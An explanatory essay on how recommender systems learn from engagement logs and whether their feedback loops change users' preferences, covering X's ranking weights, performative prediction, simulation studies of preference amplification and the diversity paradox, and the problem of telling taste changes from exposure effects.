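# Recommender systems that change the preferences they learn from, and the lag of regulation

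## How recommender systems learn from their users

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, such as videos on TikTok, posts on X, films on Disney+ or goods in an online shop. Platforms use these systems because their catalogues are far larger than anyone could look through. Some systems use collaborative filtering, which recommends items liked by people whose past choices resemble the user's. Others use content-based filtering, which recommends items similar to those the user liked before. Most large platforms now combine both methods, using neural networks trained on very large records of users' behaviour.

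The behaviour in those records is engagement, such as clicks, watch time, likes, replies and return visits. A platform can count engagement, but has to infer preferences, meaning what a person wants or values, from it. People can only engage with what they have seen, so the platform's choice of what to show them (their exposure) shapes the record it learns from. This raises the concern that a recommender may end up changing the preferences it is supposed to serve.

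### One video, from catalogue to training data

When a user opens a short-video app, the app has a few milliseconds to pick a handful of clips from tens of millions, or billions on the largest services. Running the best model on the whole catalogue for every request would take too much computation, so the app narrows the choice in stages. *RADAR* (2025) describes stages of typical size, in which a model that needs little computation cuts billions of videos to about a thousand, a somewhat better model cuts those to the low hundreds, and the most accurate model ranks the remainder. The short-video platform in *GoalRank* (2025) has more than half a billion daily users, and its last stage receives 120 candidates and shows six.

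The first pass usually represents the user and each item as lists of numbers, then selects the items whose lists are closest to the user's. One network produces the user's list from their history, another produces each item's list, and training moves a user's list closer to those of items the user is likely to engage with. X (2026) describes using this method to find posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. Ana watched two cooking videos yesterday, so her list is close to that of the knife clip, and the first pass selects the clip.

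Next comes scoring. For each surviving candidate the ranking model estimates how likely Ana is to do various things with it, such as like it, reply to it, share it or report it. A formula then turns these estimates into one number. X's formula is a weighted sum:

score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

Each p is the predicted probability of one action, and each w is the weight that the platform gives to that action. Outsiders have seldom seen the weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that all 30 ranking weights in the code X released in 2025 were set to a default of zero, with the real values kept outside the release. X published working values in August 2026. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1, a follow 4, a reply 5 and a copied link 20, according to *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026). The negative weights are much larger in magnitude.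 *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists −43.2 for tapping "not interested" and −234 for a report.

(It doesn't follow that one report cancels 468 likes. The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will act, not a tally of what other viewers have done, and a report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like.)

Suppose the knife clip were on X, and the model gave Ana a 10% chance of liking it, a 1% chance of replying, a 0.5% chance of copying the link and a 0.005% chance of reporting it. The four terms are 0.05, 0.05, 0.1 and about −0.01, so the score is roughly 0.19. Copying the link adds the most to the score, even though Ana is very unlikely to do it.

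Predicting users' reactions is a forecasting task, as Li and Gao (2026) point out in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, but the platform judges how much each reaction is worth. X's weight for replies was 13.5 in the 2023 version of its algorithm and is 5 now, and platforms often adjust such weights, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Engagement can also guide these adjustments. On the short-video platform in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation* (2025), the existing formula multiplies several predictions together. Engineers set its parameters by hand based on how it performs with live users, so they learn from users' responses as well as the model.

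Sorting by score alone might give Ana six knife clips in a row, so a re-ranking step rearranges the list. TikTok (2023) says it generally does not place two videos with the same sound or creator back to back. X halves the score of an author's second post in a feed and cuts the scores of later posts by up to three quarters. A further step moves similar posts apart, which somewhat lowers predicted engagement.

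Ana watches the clip to the end but doesn't like it, comment on it or share it, and the app logs all of this. *OneMall* (2026) describes how the shopping service of Kuaishou, a Chinese video company, turns every item shown to a user into a training example that pairs a description of the user and the item with what the user did. Items that people scroll past are informative too. *UNIQUE* (2026) describes the feed model of the Chinese search company Baidu, which takes as input the last 100 items each user saw, including those the user didn't click.

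The log contains no responses from Ana to the millions of clips she was never shown. X deliberately applies a similar limit to complaints. Antipov writes that a block or report affects ranking only if the post reached the person through the home feed, so mass reports from people who followed a link in a group chat have no comparable effect. This is a sensible defence against organised pile-ons, and it also illustrates how much of what a platform knows about its users comes from their responses to what it chose to show them.

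### What the system does with the log

Ana watched the knife clip to the end but never told anyone that she liked it. Her watching is implicit feedback, which is behaviour that a platform treats as a sign of interest even though the user didn't intend it as an opinion. TikTok treats finishing a longer video as a strong sign of interest. Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026) describes a feed that relies heavily on such signals, and users who complain that tapping "not interested" changes little. Implicit feedback is plentiful but ambiguous. Ana may have been fascinated, she may have been waiting for the man to cut himself, or she may not have been looking at the screen.

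A user's response can affect her own feed almost at once, because systems such as X's fetch her recent history for each request. Retraining is slower but changes the predictions for everybody, because the platform updates the model on newly recorded behaviour, either continuously or at intervals. *DRanker* (2026) reports that Disney+ retrains its homepage model several times a week on hundreds of millions of samples from several months of viewing.

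*Recommended Selves* (2026), an essay on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, calls social media recommenders actuarial because what they show one person depends largely on what similar people have engaged with. An insurer similarly sets a young driver's premium based on the accidents of other young drivers. If Ana's tastes shift, the evidence of that shift can affect what the system offers to people who resemble her, even if she never meets them.

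A system that showed only its best guesses would learn little about new clips or about tastes Ana has not yet had a chance to reveal. Exploration means showing some items partly to find out how people respond. TikTok occasionally includes videos outside a user's expressed interests, to widen the feed and to get a better sense of what is popular. X's published settings boost new, little-viewed posts from accounts with few followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place. The simulated platform in *LLM-Augmented Digital Twin for Policy Evaluation in Short-Video Platforms* (2026) explores in stages. It gives a new video about 100 test views, then about 500 if enough people keep watching, and spreads it widely only if it continues to do well. Exploration makes some recommendations worse in the short run, because some test views go to people who would rather have seen something else.

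Reinforcement learning trains software using the rewards that follow its actions, rather than a fixed set of correct answers. In a video feed, the action is choosing a clip, the reward is some measure of engagement, and the user is the environment the software acts on. Engineers define the reward, and the software learns through training which choices produce it.

How far ahead the reward extends then makes a large difference. A myopic objective counts only the response to the next recommendation. A long-horizon objective counts engagement over many future interactions, usually as a sum in which later rewards weigh less:

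r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the next recommendation, r₁ is the reward from the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, only the first term remains, and the objective is myopic.

Suppose the app can show Ana either the knife clip, which she will watch for 40 seconds, or the opening of a serial about two feuding restaurants, which she will give up on after 25. The serial also gives her a slight taste for feuds, so she watches ten later clips for 8 seconds longer each. Under a myopic objective the app shows the knife clip, but under a long-horizon objective with γ close to 1 it shows the serial, because the extra viewing later brings the serial's total to nearly 105 seconds. The calculation doesn't depend on whether Ana is glad she found the serial or comes to regret it.

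Real recommender systems are hard to classify by how far ahead they are trained to optimize, because companies also choose between models by testing them on live users. The test in *GoalRank* ran for at least fourteen days and tracked total time in the app, among other measures. A company may therefore choose a model for its effect on engagement over two weeks, even if the model was trained to optimize only the next screen.

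### The argument for acting early

Ana's app contains a feedback loop in which recommendations affect behaviour and that behaviour trains later recommendations. In *When do recommender systems amplify user preferences?*, a summary of research at Facebook, Bhagat, Kalyanaraman and colleagues (2021) describe the hopeful version, in which the system learns what people want and serves them better each time. They then ask what happens if people's preferences drift towards the items on offer, some of which may be bad for them. Their mathematical model assumes a slight drift of this kind. Whether real users' preferences drift, and by how much, is a separate and important question.

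The argument for intervening early runs as follows.

- **Premise 1.** Recommenders change what people want, not only what they see. (Ana may have had a taste for knives all along, which the feed merely uncovered.)
- **Premise 2.** The changed behaviour becomes training data, so the effect compounds. (Boredom, exploration and the rest of Ana's life might damp the effect on each turn of the loop.)
- **Premise 3.** This happens faster than policy can detect, decide and enforce. (A model may retrain within days while the tastes of its users move over years, which would give a regulator time.)
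- **Premise 4.** Some of the changes are bad and hard to reverse. (People take up and drop enthusiasms constantly, and anyone who calls a new one bad needs a standard beyond disliking it.)
- **Conclusion.** Brakes and monitoring must be in place before the harm is proved.

Here, a "brake" is anything that slows or weakens the loop, whether the platform adopts it or a law requires it, and "monitoring" is measurement that could reveal a change in users while the loop is still running.

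The argument depends heavily on Premise 1. If feeds change only what users see, a platform can undo much of the effect by changing the ranking, and Ana still wants what she wanted before. The existence of a filter bubble, meaning exposure that personalisation has narrowed, therefore doesn't establish the premise. TikTok acknowledges that its feed may narrow what users see, but this doesn't imply that anyone's tastes have changed.

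The four premises also do not, on their own, justify applying a brake before the harm is proved. A brake has drawbacks, perhaps a duller feed for Ana or a worse chance of discovering something she would have loved. The argument must also show that these drawbacks are smaller than the expected harm of waiting, which depends on the brake. Keeping a small group of users on an older system for comparison has few drawbacks, so it could be worth doing on fairly weak evidence for the premises, whereas a ban on personalised feeds would need much stronger evidence.

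## What a feedback loop is and when it amplifies itself

Some feedback loops dampen changes, as when a thermostat switches the heating off because the room has warmed up. Others amplify them, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and a faint hum grows into a howl. Which happens depends on the loop's gain, the factor by which a small disturbance is multiplied each time it goes around the loop. The disturbance keeps growing if the gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1. Premise 2 of the argument for acting early, that the effect of recommendations compounds, is equivalent to the claim that the loop between a recommender and its users has a gain above 1.

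### Three loops in one feed

Whether that is true depends on the type of loop. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) sorts the loops in automated decision-making by the part of the process that a decision affects. Of its five types, the data loop, the preference loop and the population loop matter most for recommenders.

In the data loop, recommendations change the data the system learns from, because its log covers only the items it showed. Lenders have the same problem, since they find out whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. This loop can run without any change in the preferences of Ana, the viewer with the knife clip. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), a systematic review, concentrates on the data loop and treats changes in users' preferences as a separate matter.

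In the preference loop, recommendations change what people want, and the system then trains on their changed behaviour. Premise 1 depends on this loop.

In the population loop, recommendations change who uses the system. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand native speakers best. Other speakers stop using them, so new recordings come only from the people who stayed, and the next model may serve those who left even worse. The company may not notice, because the people with complaints no longer appear in its data.

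*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes a population loop with 1,000 users in groups of 495 and 505. Members of the smaller group have a 40% chance of getting a recommendation, and members of the larger group have a 50% chance. Users who get none leave, and newcomers replace them, joining each group in proportion to its current share. If those odds hold every round, the smaller group's expected share falls from 49.5% to 47% after one round and to about 26% after ten. Average interest in the platform's content rises, although no individual user has become more interested.

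A data loop can also look much like a preference loop. Suppose Ana always finishes half of the cooking clips and half of the gardening clips she sees. By chance, her first hundred clips are 60 about cooking and 40 about gardening, so she finishes 30 and 20. A crude system that counts finished clips estimates that she prefers cooking by 60 to 40. It squares those odds to favour the topic with the higher count, so the next hundred clips are split 69 to 31. She again finishes half of each, the system trains on the result, and the next two batches contain 84 and then 96 cooking clips. In the fourth batch, she finishes 48 cooking clips and 2 gardening clips.

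Anyone who read only the list of finished clips would think that Ana had gone off gardening. The clue is in the rate, because she still finishes half of whatever gardening she sees. (A ranking model that estimates the chance of a response to each clip, as X's does, avoids this particular mistake. It still knows little about clips it rarely shows.)

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) studies this confusion in a simulation of 100 users with fixed tastes. At each step, every user picks one item based on how much she expects to enjoy it and its place in the list, with tenth place carrying about a sixth of the weight of first. The paper compares four ordinary recommendation methods with two benchmarks, one that orders items at random and one that orders them by how much each user would actually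 enjoy them.

The researchers then measured how much similar users' choices overlapped. When they trained each system only once, the overlap rose slightly above the level that perfect recommendations would produce, then fell back. When they retrained at every step, all four ordinary methods pushed the overlap above that level, and the overlap kept growing without making users any better off. The users who benefited least from the platform had generally become most like their nearest neighbours.

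So the logged behaviour of a platform's users can grow more alike even if nobody's tastes change. Convergence in behaviour is weak evidence for Premise 1 unless someone has ruled out the data loop.

### An illustrative model of the preference loop

A small model helps to show when a preference loop amplifies itself. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and not a description of any real platform. Let p be Ana's interest in topic A, on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that she likes A and everything else equally. The feed gives topic A a share s of her session:

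s = pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

After the session, her interest moves part of the way towards what she saw:

new p = p + a(s − p)

The number k measures how steeply the feed responds to her interest. If p is 0.6 and k is 1, the feed matches her interest and topic A gets 60% of the session. With k = 2 the feed exaggerates her preference and topic A gets 69%, and with k = 0.5 it weakens that preference and topic A gets 55%. A feed that always showed only her favourite topic would have an infinite k.

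The number a describes how impressionable Ana is. At a = 0 the feed has no effect on her, and at a = 1 she wants exactly the mix she has just seen. (Interest that moves towards exposure is only one possible rule, and people also get sick of things.)

Suppose Ana starts very close to indifference, at p = 0.51, with k = 2 and a = 0.1. The feed doubles her deviation from 0.5 and gives topic A 52% of the session. She moves a tenth of the way from 0.51 to 0.52, which takes her to 0.511. Her deviation has grown from 0.010 to 0.011, a gain of 1.1. In general, the gain near p = 0.5 is

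1 + a(k − 1)

At a gain of 1.1 per session, a small deviation doubles about every 7.3 sessions. With k = 0.5 and the same a, the gain is 0.95, and a deviation halves about every 13.5 sessions.

Whether the loop amplifies depends only on whether k is above 1, while a sets the speed. If k is exactly 1, Ana's interest stays the same however impressionable she is, because the feed always shows her the mix she already wants. In this model, then, a personalised feed amplifies her interest only when it exaggerates that interest.

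The doubling can't continue indefinitely because p can't exceed 1. With k = 2 and a starting value of 0.55, Ana's p reaches 0.60 in about 7 or 8 sessions, 0.76 after 20 and 0.89 after 30, then rises more slowly. If she had started at 0.45, p would have fallen by the same amounts. A slight initial leaning, possibly just her mood when she installed the app, determines which topic comes to dominate.

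Suppose that between sessions, Ana's friends, job and boredom pull her back towards 0.5 by a fraction b of her deviation. The gain becomes 1 + a(k − 1) − b, and the loop dies away if b is larger than a(k − 1). With the numbers above, b would have to exceed 0.1. Premise 2 therefore depends on whether the feed's pull is stronger than the pull of everything else, so it could hold for some users or topics and not others.

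De Pasquale and colleagues treat recommendation as a problem in control theory, the engineering of systems that steer by feedback, such as autopilots. In their model, users follow the same rule as Ana, moving a fixed fraction of the way towards what they see. The recommender has an infinite k, so it shows content at 1 to anyone above 0.5 and content at 0 to everyone else. Two groups of users, one initially spread between 0.3 and 0.5 and the other between 0.5 and 0.7, end up at opposite extremes.

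The researchers then replace a fifth of the recommendations with random content from anywhere on the scale. A keen user now sees content that averages 0.9 instead of 1, so their interest hovers around 0.9 and the gap between the groups narrows. In this model the random content lowers engagement, because users respond only to what matches their views. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that real people also engage with things that offend or enrage them, so the real trade-off may differ.

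### When repeated retraining settles down

In the illustrative model, the feed always has an exact measure of Ana's interest. A real recommender has to estimate it from data, and the data depend on the previous estimate. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the standard mathematics for this in *Performative Prediction* (2020). They call a prediction performative when it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. If a bank charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that they are likely to default, the higher rate makes default more likely.

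In ordinary machine learning, engineers pick the model settings θ that minimise the average loss (a measure of error) on a fixed body of data. In performative prediction, each choice of θ produces its own data, D(θ). Each retraining finds the best settings for the data that the current model produced. A model is performatively stable if retraining returns the same model, meaning that no other settings would give a lower average loss on the data it produced.

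Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the data, meaning how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. Earth mover's distance measures this shift as, roughly, the least work needed to reshape one heap of data into another. γ is the strong convexity of the loss. If the loss is a bowl with the best model at the bottom, γ is a lower limit on how sharply the bowl curves. β is the smoothness of the loss, an upper limit on how fast the bowl's slope can change as the model or the data change.

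If two models are a distance d apart, the data they produce differ by at most εd. That difference can change the slope of the bowl by at most βεd. Since the bowl curves at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point can move by at most βεd/γ. Retraining therefore multiplies the distance between the two models by at most εβ/γ, and if this number is below 1, the models get closer. At 0.5, each retraining at least halves the distance to the stable model, and ten retrainings reduce it to less than a thousandth of its original size. As with the gain in Ana's model, the data must not respond too strongly to the model, nor the model to the data.

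The conditions are demanding. For each one, Perdomo and colleagues give an example where the guarantee fails without it, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, repeats that all of them are needed. Large recommenders use neural networks, whose loss is not convex and can have many separate low points. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) extends the convergence result to some losses of this kind, but only by assuming a different limit on how strongly the data respond to the model.

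Sudden jumps cause trouble too. Suppose a navigation app tells all drivers that a road will be clear, so they all take it and cause a jam. If the app retrains on the jam and predicts another, everyone stays away and the road is clear. Perdomo and colleagues give a mathematical version in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 for ever and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common wherever someone acts on whether a prediction crosses a threshold. A feed that shows six of 120 candidates has such a threshold between sixth and seventh place, although the jumps may average out over millions of users.

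Even if retraining settles on a stable model, that model may not have the lowest loss. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, for example, that the chance of heads is 70% plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 70% makes the true chance 74%, retraining raises the forecast to 74%, the true chance becomes 74.8%, and the process settles at 75%, where the forecast is exactly right. Yet a forecast of about 83% has a lower average squared error, even though the true chance is then only about 77%, because the higher forecast makes the coin more biased and therefore easier to predict. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and optimal models are close together when the data respond only weakly to the forecast, so the difference matters most when the forecast's influence is strong.

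Stability also doesn't imply that users are well served or that their interests resemble the ones they started with. In the illustrative model with k = 2, Ana's interest can settle at p = 1. The feed then shows her only topic A, she wants only topic A, every prediction is right and retraining changes nothing. An engineer looking at the error rate would conclude that the system was working very well.

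The basic theory also fits slowly changing tastes rather badly. Perdomo and colleagues assume that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, so the data depend only on the current feed. But Ana may respond differently to an identical feed after a year of feud videos than on her first day, because earlier feeds have changed her tastes.

### Simulated tastes that run to extremes

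Researchers were simulating users with changeable tastes before this theory existed. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) represent a user's interest in an item as a number with no upper or lower limit. In their basic example, a click raises the number and an ignored recommendation lowers it. Higher interest makes clicks more likely, so the process reinforces itself. They call the process degenerate if interest eventually moves arbitrarily far from its starting point, and prove that, under mild conditions, this happens with any item the system never stops showing.

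They then ran five recommenders for 5,000 steps, each showing five items at a time. A system that knew which items would change the user fastest pushed interests to extremes soonest, followed by one that knew the user's current interests perfectly. Two standard methods that learn by trial and error were slower. Random recommendation was slowest, but it also eventually pushed interests to extremes. Better knowledge of the user therefore sped up the drift. In this model, a platform can prevent the drift only by limiting how often it shows each item, which requires a catalogue that grows at a steady rate or faster.

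Much of this result comes from assuming that interest has no ceiling and that, once high, it is always pushed higher. The conclusion may not hold in a model that includes the influence of Ana's life outside the system.

*Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021), the full paper behind the Facebook research summary, makes a different criticism, which is that Jiang and colleagues treat items as unrelated. Collaborative filtering works because a user's response to one item helps predict their response to similar ones. Kalimeris and colleagues therefore model a recommender based on matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that represents each user and item as a list of numbers and scores an item by comparing its list with the user's. They assume that people like well-matched items slightly more than the system predicts, and badly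 matched items slightly less.

From this they prove that the only resting point is a user with no leanings, and that any leaning, however slight, grows at every step. They also simulated users on 100,000 invented items and on real film and song ratings, and the predicted chance that a user would like an item moved towards 0 or 1. Their model has two settings that correspond roughly to k and a. When the system favoured high-scoring items more strongly, it concentrated sooner on items that matched the user's initial leanings. More sensitive users became extreme faster.

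Kalimeris and colleagues define a user's enthusiasm relative to the system's current estimate of it, and assume that it is always a little higher. However high the system's estimate of Ana's interest in knives, she is a little keener, so the estimate never catches up. Real people may behave like this for a while with some topics. The proof shows what would follow if they always did so with every topic.

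The paper also reports a three-week experiment on Facebook's video feed. The team picked users who had seen borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos over a week, and put about 37,000 in each of the treatment and control groups. For the treatment group, Facebook multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1. These users saw progressively fewer of them than the control group, and their likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

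The experiment measured what people saw and how they engaged, but not what they wanted. Engagement may have risen simply because the feed had been overestimating their appetite for this material, which would be a data loop. The experiment is good evidence that a platform can weaken a loop without losing engagement, but it provides little evidence of whether the loop had changed anyone's tastes.

### The diversity paradox

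Suppose one shopper buys only knives, another only paint and a third only seeds, and a recommender then persuades each of them to buy coffee as well. Each basket is now more varied, but the baskets are more alike, and coffee makes up half of what the shop sells. Researchers use the term "diversity paradox" for this rise in individual variety combined with a fall in collective variety.

Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025) found the diversity paradox in simulations based on Amazon purchases, in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*. Four months later, much the same team reinterpreted it in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026), using purchase records from 1,021 Amazon customers and listening records from 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They trained eight kinds of recommender on the early months of these records,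 then simulated two years of daily choices, retraining the recommenders every month.

The main setting in their simulation is the adoption rate, the chance that a user picks from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently. They tried rates of 0, 20, 50, 80 and 100%. They measured variety with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when a user's purchases are spread evenly over the items they buy and approaches 1 when a few items dominate.

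At the end of the two years in the Amazon simulations, users with higher adoption rates mostly spread their own purchases somewhat more evenly, while sales across the whole shop became more concentrated. With one recommender, the collective Gini coefficient rose from 0.71 at zero adoption to 0.95 at full adoption. With the same recommender, coffee sales were 36% higher at 80% adoption than at 20%, and sales of electrical outlets were 86% lower. On Last.fm, individual listening became much more even as adoption rose, but collective variety changed little.

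Within each simulation, however, individual diversity fell over the two years, at every fixed adoption rate and on both datasets. With heavier use of recommendations, people's consumption started out more varied but followed a similar decline. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual variety comes from comparing end points, and that the feedback loop gradually narrows what people consume.

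That conclusion is hard to reconcile with one of their own settings. Individual diversity also fell when the adoption rate was zero, meaning nobody took any recommendations, so the recommender can't have caused that decline. A likelier cause is the rule for independent choices. Under that rule, 40% of the items a user considers are current bestsellers and another 40% are items the same user has often bought before, so simulated users' choices will narrow with or without a recommender.

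The measure may also contribute, because someone who has bought ten different things once each has a Gini coefficient of 0, which can only rise as repeat purchases build up. It also doesn't account for how many different things a person buys, so a customer who divides all purchases equally between coffee and batteries also scores 0. The study gives good reason to follow people over time instead of comparing them once at the end. But it is weak evidence that recommenders narrow individuals' choices, and its comparison between adoption rates suggests the opposite.

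### When the system also makes the content

A recommender usually selects from things that other people have made. If software also generates the clips, users' choices can change what the catalogue contains. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this case. In each round, a generative model produces several candidates and a simulated user picks the one closest to her preferences. The next version of the model trains on the picks, and the user's preferences shift towards its average output.

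Wei and colleagues prove that if the model trains only on the picks, any item with a large enough head start eventually crowds out everything else. Which item does so depends on where the process began. If each round also mixes in enough data from a fixed outside source, the process reaches the same end point wherever it starts.

They tested this with an image generator and ten classes of picture. When the simulated user preferred aeroplanes at the start, aeroplanes went from about 10% of the output to more than 95% in 20 rounds. When the user preferred cats, cats came to dominate the output. When 90% of the training images in each round were real photographs, evenly divided between the classes, the output stayed close to even in both cases.

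At the strength of preference used in the experiment, the theorem guarantees a single end point only if picks make up less than about one part in ten billion of the training data. Wei and colleagues say that their bounds assume the worst case. The run with 10% suggests that the real limit is much higher, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

The aeroplane run is also mostly a data loop. The generator collapsed because it trained on what the simulated user picked. She wanted aeroplanes from the beginning, and her preferences could move only 1% of the way towards the model's output in each round. Varying how quickly preferences adapt changed how fast they drifted but had little effect on the collapse.

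### What a simulation cannot settle

A simulation can't show that real people's tastes move towards what they see, because the researcher has to decide in advance whether they do. Chaney and colleagues assumed that tastes stay fixed and found that their simulated users grew more alike, while Jiang and colleagues assumed that clicks strengthen interest and found that their users' interests became extreme. A platform with only its own engagement log could explain a narrowing pattern in it under either assumption.

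Barlacchi and colleagues began with real purchases, but their rules generated every choice after the starting period, so using real data didn't remove the difficulty. They acknowledge that simulations depend on assumptions that may not hold on real platforms, but say researchers use them because platforms restrict access, field experiments are short, and other teams can seldom repeat them.

Simulations are more useful for finding out which facts would matter if someone could measure them. In the illustrative model, those facts are k, a and the pull of the rest of life. A platform could estimate k from its own records and experiments if it had a decent measure of what users want. Estimating a is much harder because it requires evidence about how people change. With k = 2, a = 0.1 and one session a day, a small leaning doubles in about a week. If a is 0.001 instead, doubling takes nearly two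 years, and a modest pull from friends, work or boredom could easily cancel the growth.

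## What counts as a change of preference

Measuring how impressionable people are, which is the parameter a in the illustrative model, requires first deciding what counts as a change in them. Suppose Ana's app shows her an episode of the serial about the feuding restaurants, and she taps on it. The tap is a click, a single event that could reflect interest, a misleading thumbnail or a mistake. If she later opens the app every night in bed without really deciding to, she has a habit, which is behaviour that a situation triggers and that can continue after the enjoyment ends. If she gives the serial five stars, she has stated a liking. If it persuades her that the city should cap restaurant rents, it has changed a political attitude, which is her view of a policy, party or group. If she thinks it over and is still glad to have the serial in her life, she has a preference that she endorses on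 reflection.

Any of these can change without the others. Ana might keep clicking on feuds for months after she has stopped enjoying them, or change her mind about rents while her taste in videos stays the same. Even buying a product is an imperfect sign of liking it. *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2022) points to the one-star and two-star reviews left on Amazon by confirmed buyers, who had to choose the product before they could try it.

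A preference is closest to what Ana would endorse on reflection. Clicks, habits and ratings are evidence of a preference, though sometimes poor evidence. A preference should also last longer than a mood. If Ana watches only food videos because she skipped lunch, and stops once she has eaten, her preferences have not changed.

### Other explanations for the same log

Suppose the log shows Ana watching more and more feud videos. The feed may have changed her taste, but at least four other things would leave a similar record. She may pick feuds because the feed now offers her little else. The feed may have taken months to learn a taste she always had. Ana may have discovered a taste, like someone who first tries a mango at forty and loves it. Or she may be watching feuds only because she is bored with cooking videos, and her interest in cooking would recover after a break.

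A real change in Ana's taste might also have a cause other than the app, such as a new flatmate who runs a restaurant. Preference drift includes changes from any cause, while a preference shift is only the part that the recommender causes. Measuring the shift therefore requires estimating what Ana would have wanted without the recommender.

### The identification problem

An identification problem arises when two explanations predict the same data, so that collecting more of that data can't settle which is right. Suppose feuds make up 30% of Ana's feed and 30% of her clicks in January, and 60% of both in June. Her interest seems to have doubled. But suppose the app showed her 1,000 clips in each month, with these results:

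| | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Feud clips shown | 300 | 600 |
| Feud clips clicked | 30 | 60 |
| Other clips shown | 700 | 400 |
| Other clips clicked | 70 | 40 |
| Feuds as a share of clicks | 30% | 60% |

Ana clicked on a tenth of everything in both months. In general, if feuds make up a share s of the feed, and she clicks on a fraction c of feud clips and a fraction d of other clips, then feuds make up this share of her clicks:

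sc / (sc + (1 − s)d)

When c and d are equal, this is simply s. Fixed preferences therefore explain the whole rise.

They aren't the only possible explanation, though. The app presumably showed her the most promising feud clips first, and had to include weaker ones to get from 300 to 600. If her taste hadn't changed, she might have clicked on 10% of the strongest 300 and 4% of the rest, for a total of 42 clicks. On that assumption, she has become keener, because she clicked 60 times. The opposite mistake is also possible, because a ranking model that gets better at picking feud clips will raise her click rate even if her taste stays the same.

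Random exposure avoids much of this problem. The app could set aside 20 of the 1,000 places for random clips from a fixed pool, half of them about feuds, and compare Ana's responses in January and June. Changes in the rest of the feed wouldn't affect which test clips she saw. However, a rise in her click rate from 10% to 20% on ten test clips means only one more click, so the app would have to average over thousands of users.

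Platforms can also correct their existing logs to some extent. If the app recorded each clip's chance of being shown, it can give more weight to responses to the unlikely ones, so that a response to a clip with a 5% chance of appearing counts 20 times. Adomavicius and colleagues describe this method, called inverse propensity scoring, and note that its estimates can vary a lot. The method also can't help with clips that had no chance of appearing.

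Test clips can reveal drift, but not what caused it. To find the cause, the platform could randomly assign some users feeds with many feud videos and others feeds with few, then show everyone the same test clips. Discovery would still be hard to rule out, because people who have just found out about feud videos will click on more of them whether they acquired the taste or had it all along. To check for this, the platform could show a handful of feud videos to the users who had seen few. If their clicks on feud videos rise to match the other group's almost at once, discovery is the more likely explanation.

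Surveys can cover things that clicks don't, such as whether Ana is glad about what she watched last month. Choices off the platform are also useful, because the app's ranking doesn't control them. If Ana buys a book about restaurant feuds, or searches for them on a service that has no record of her, a narrow feed is no longer enough to explain her interest, though discovery still is.

### Watching more than one wants to

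So far, we have assumed that Ana has a single set of wants. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) drops this assumption. It describes a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host refills the bowl, although the guest may have been hoping someone would take it away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, they would probably have welcomed a refill.

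Their model divides a user into an impulsive self, system 1, and a reflective self, system 2. An item appeals to the impulsive self with probability m, and the user then moves on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to leave. The reflective self gets an average value v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item there is a probability q that it still wants more. Each item also costs the user W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. The expected length of a session, in items, is

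1/(1 − q) + m/(1 − m)

and the user's expected welfare, which Kleinberg and colleagues measure by the reflective self's preferences, is

(v − W)/(1 − q) − mW/(1 − m)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the reflective self wants, and the second covers the items the user watches after that. Kleinberg and colleagues call m the "moreishness" of the content.

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.9. If m is 0, the average session lasts 10 items and welfare is 10. Switching to content with an m of 0.8 adds four unwanted items, so the average session lasts 14 items and welfare falls to 6. When m reaches about 0.91, the average session lasts 20 items and welfare is 0. Beyond that point, the user stops opening the app because they can foresee how visits will go. An engineer would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if only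 moreishness varies, engagement is highest exactly where welfare reaches zero.

The platform could also have lengthened the session from 10 items to 14 by finding content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer. In that case m is 0, q is about 0.93 and welfare is 14. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform can't tell from it which change it has made. Moreishness can also raise welfare if more moreish items are more valuable. If v is 2 + m, for example, welfare rises until m is about 0.68 and then falls.

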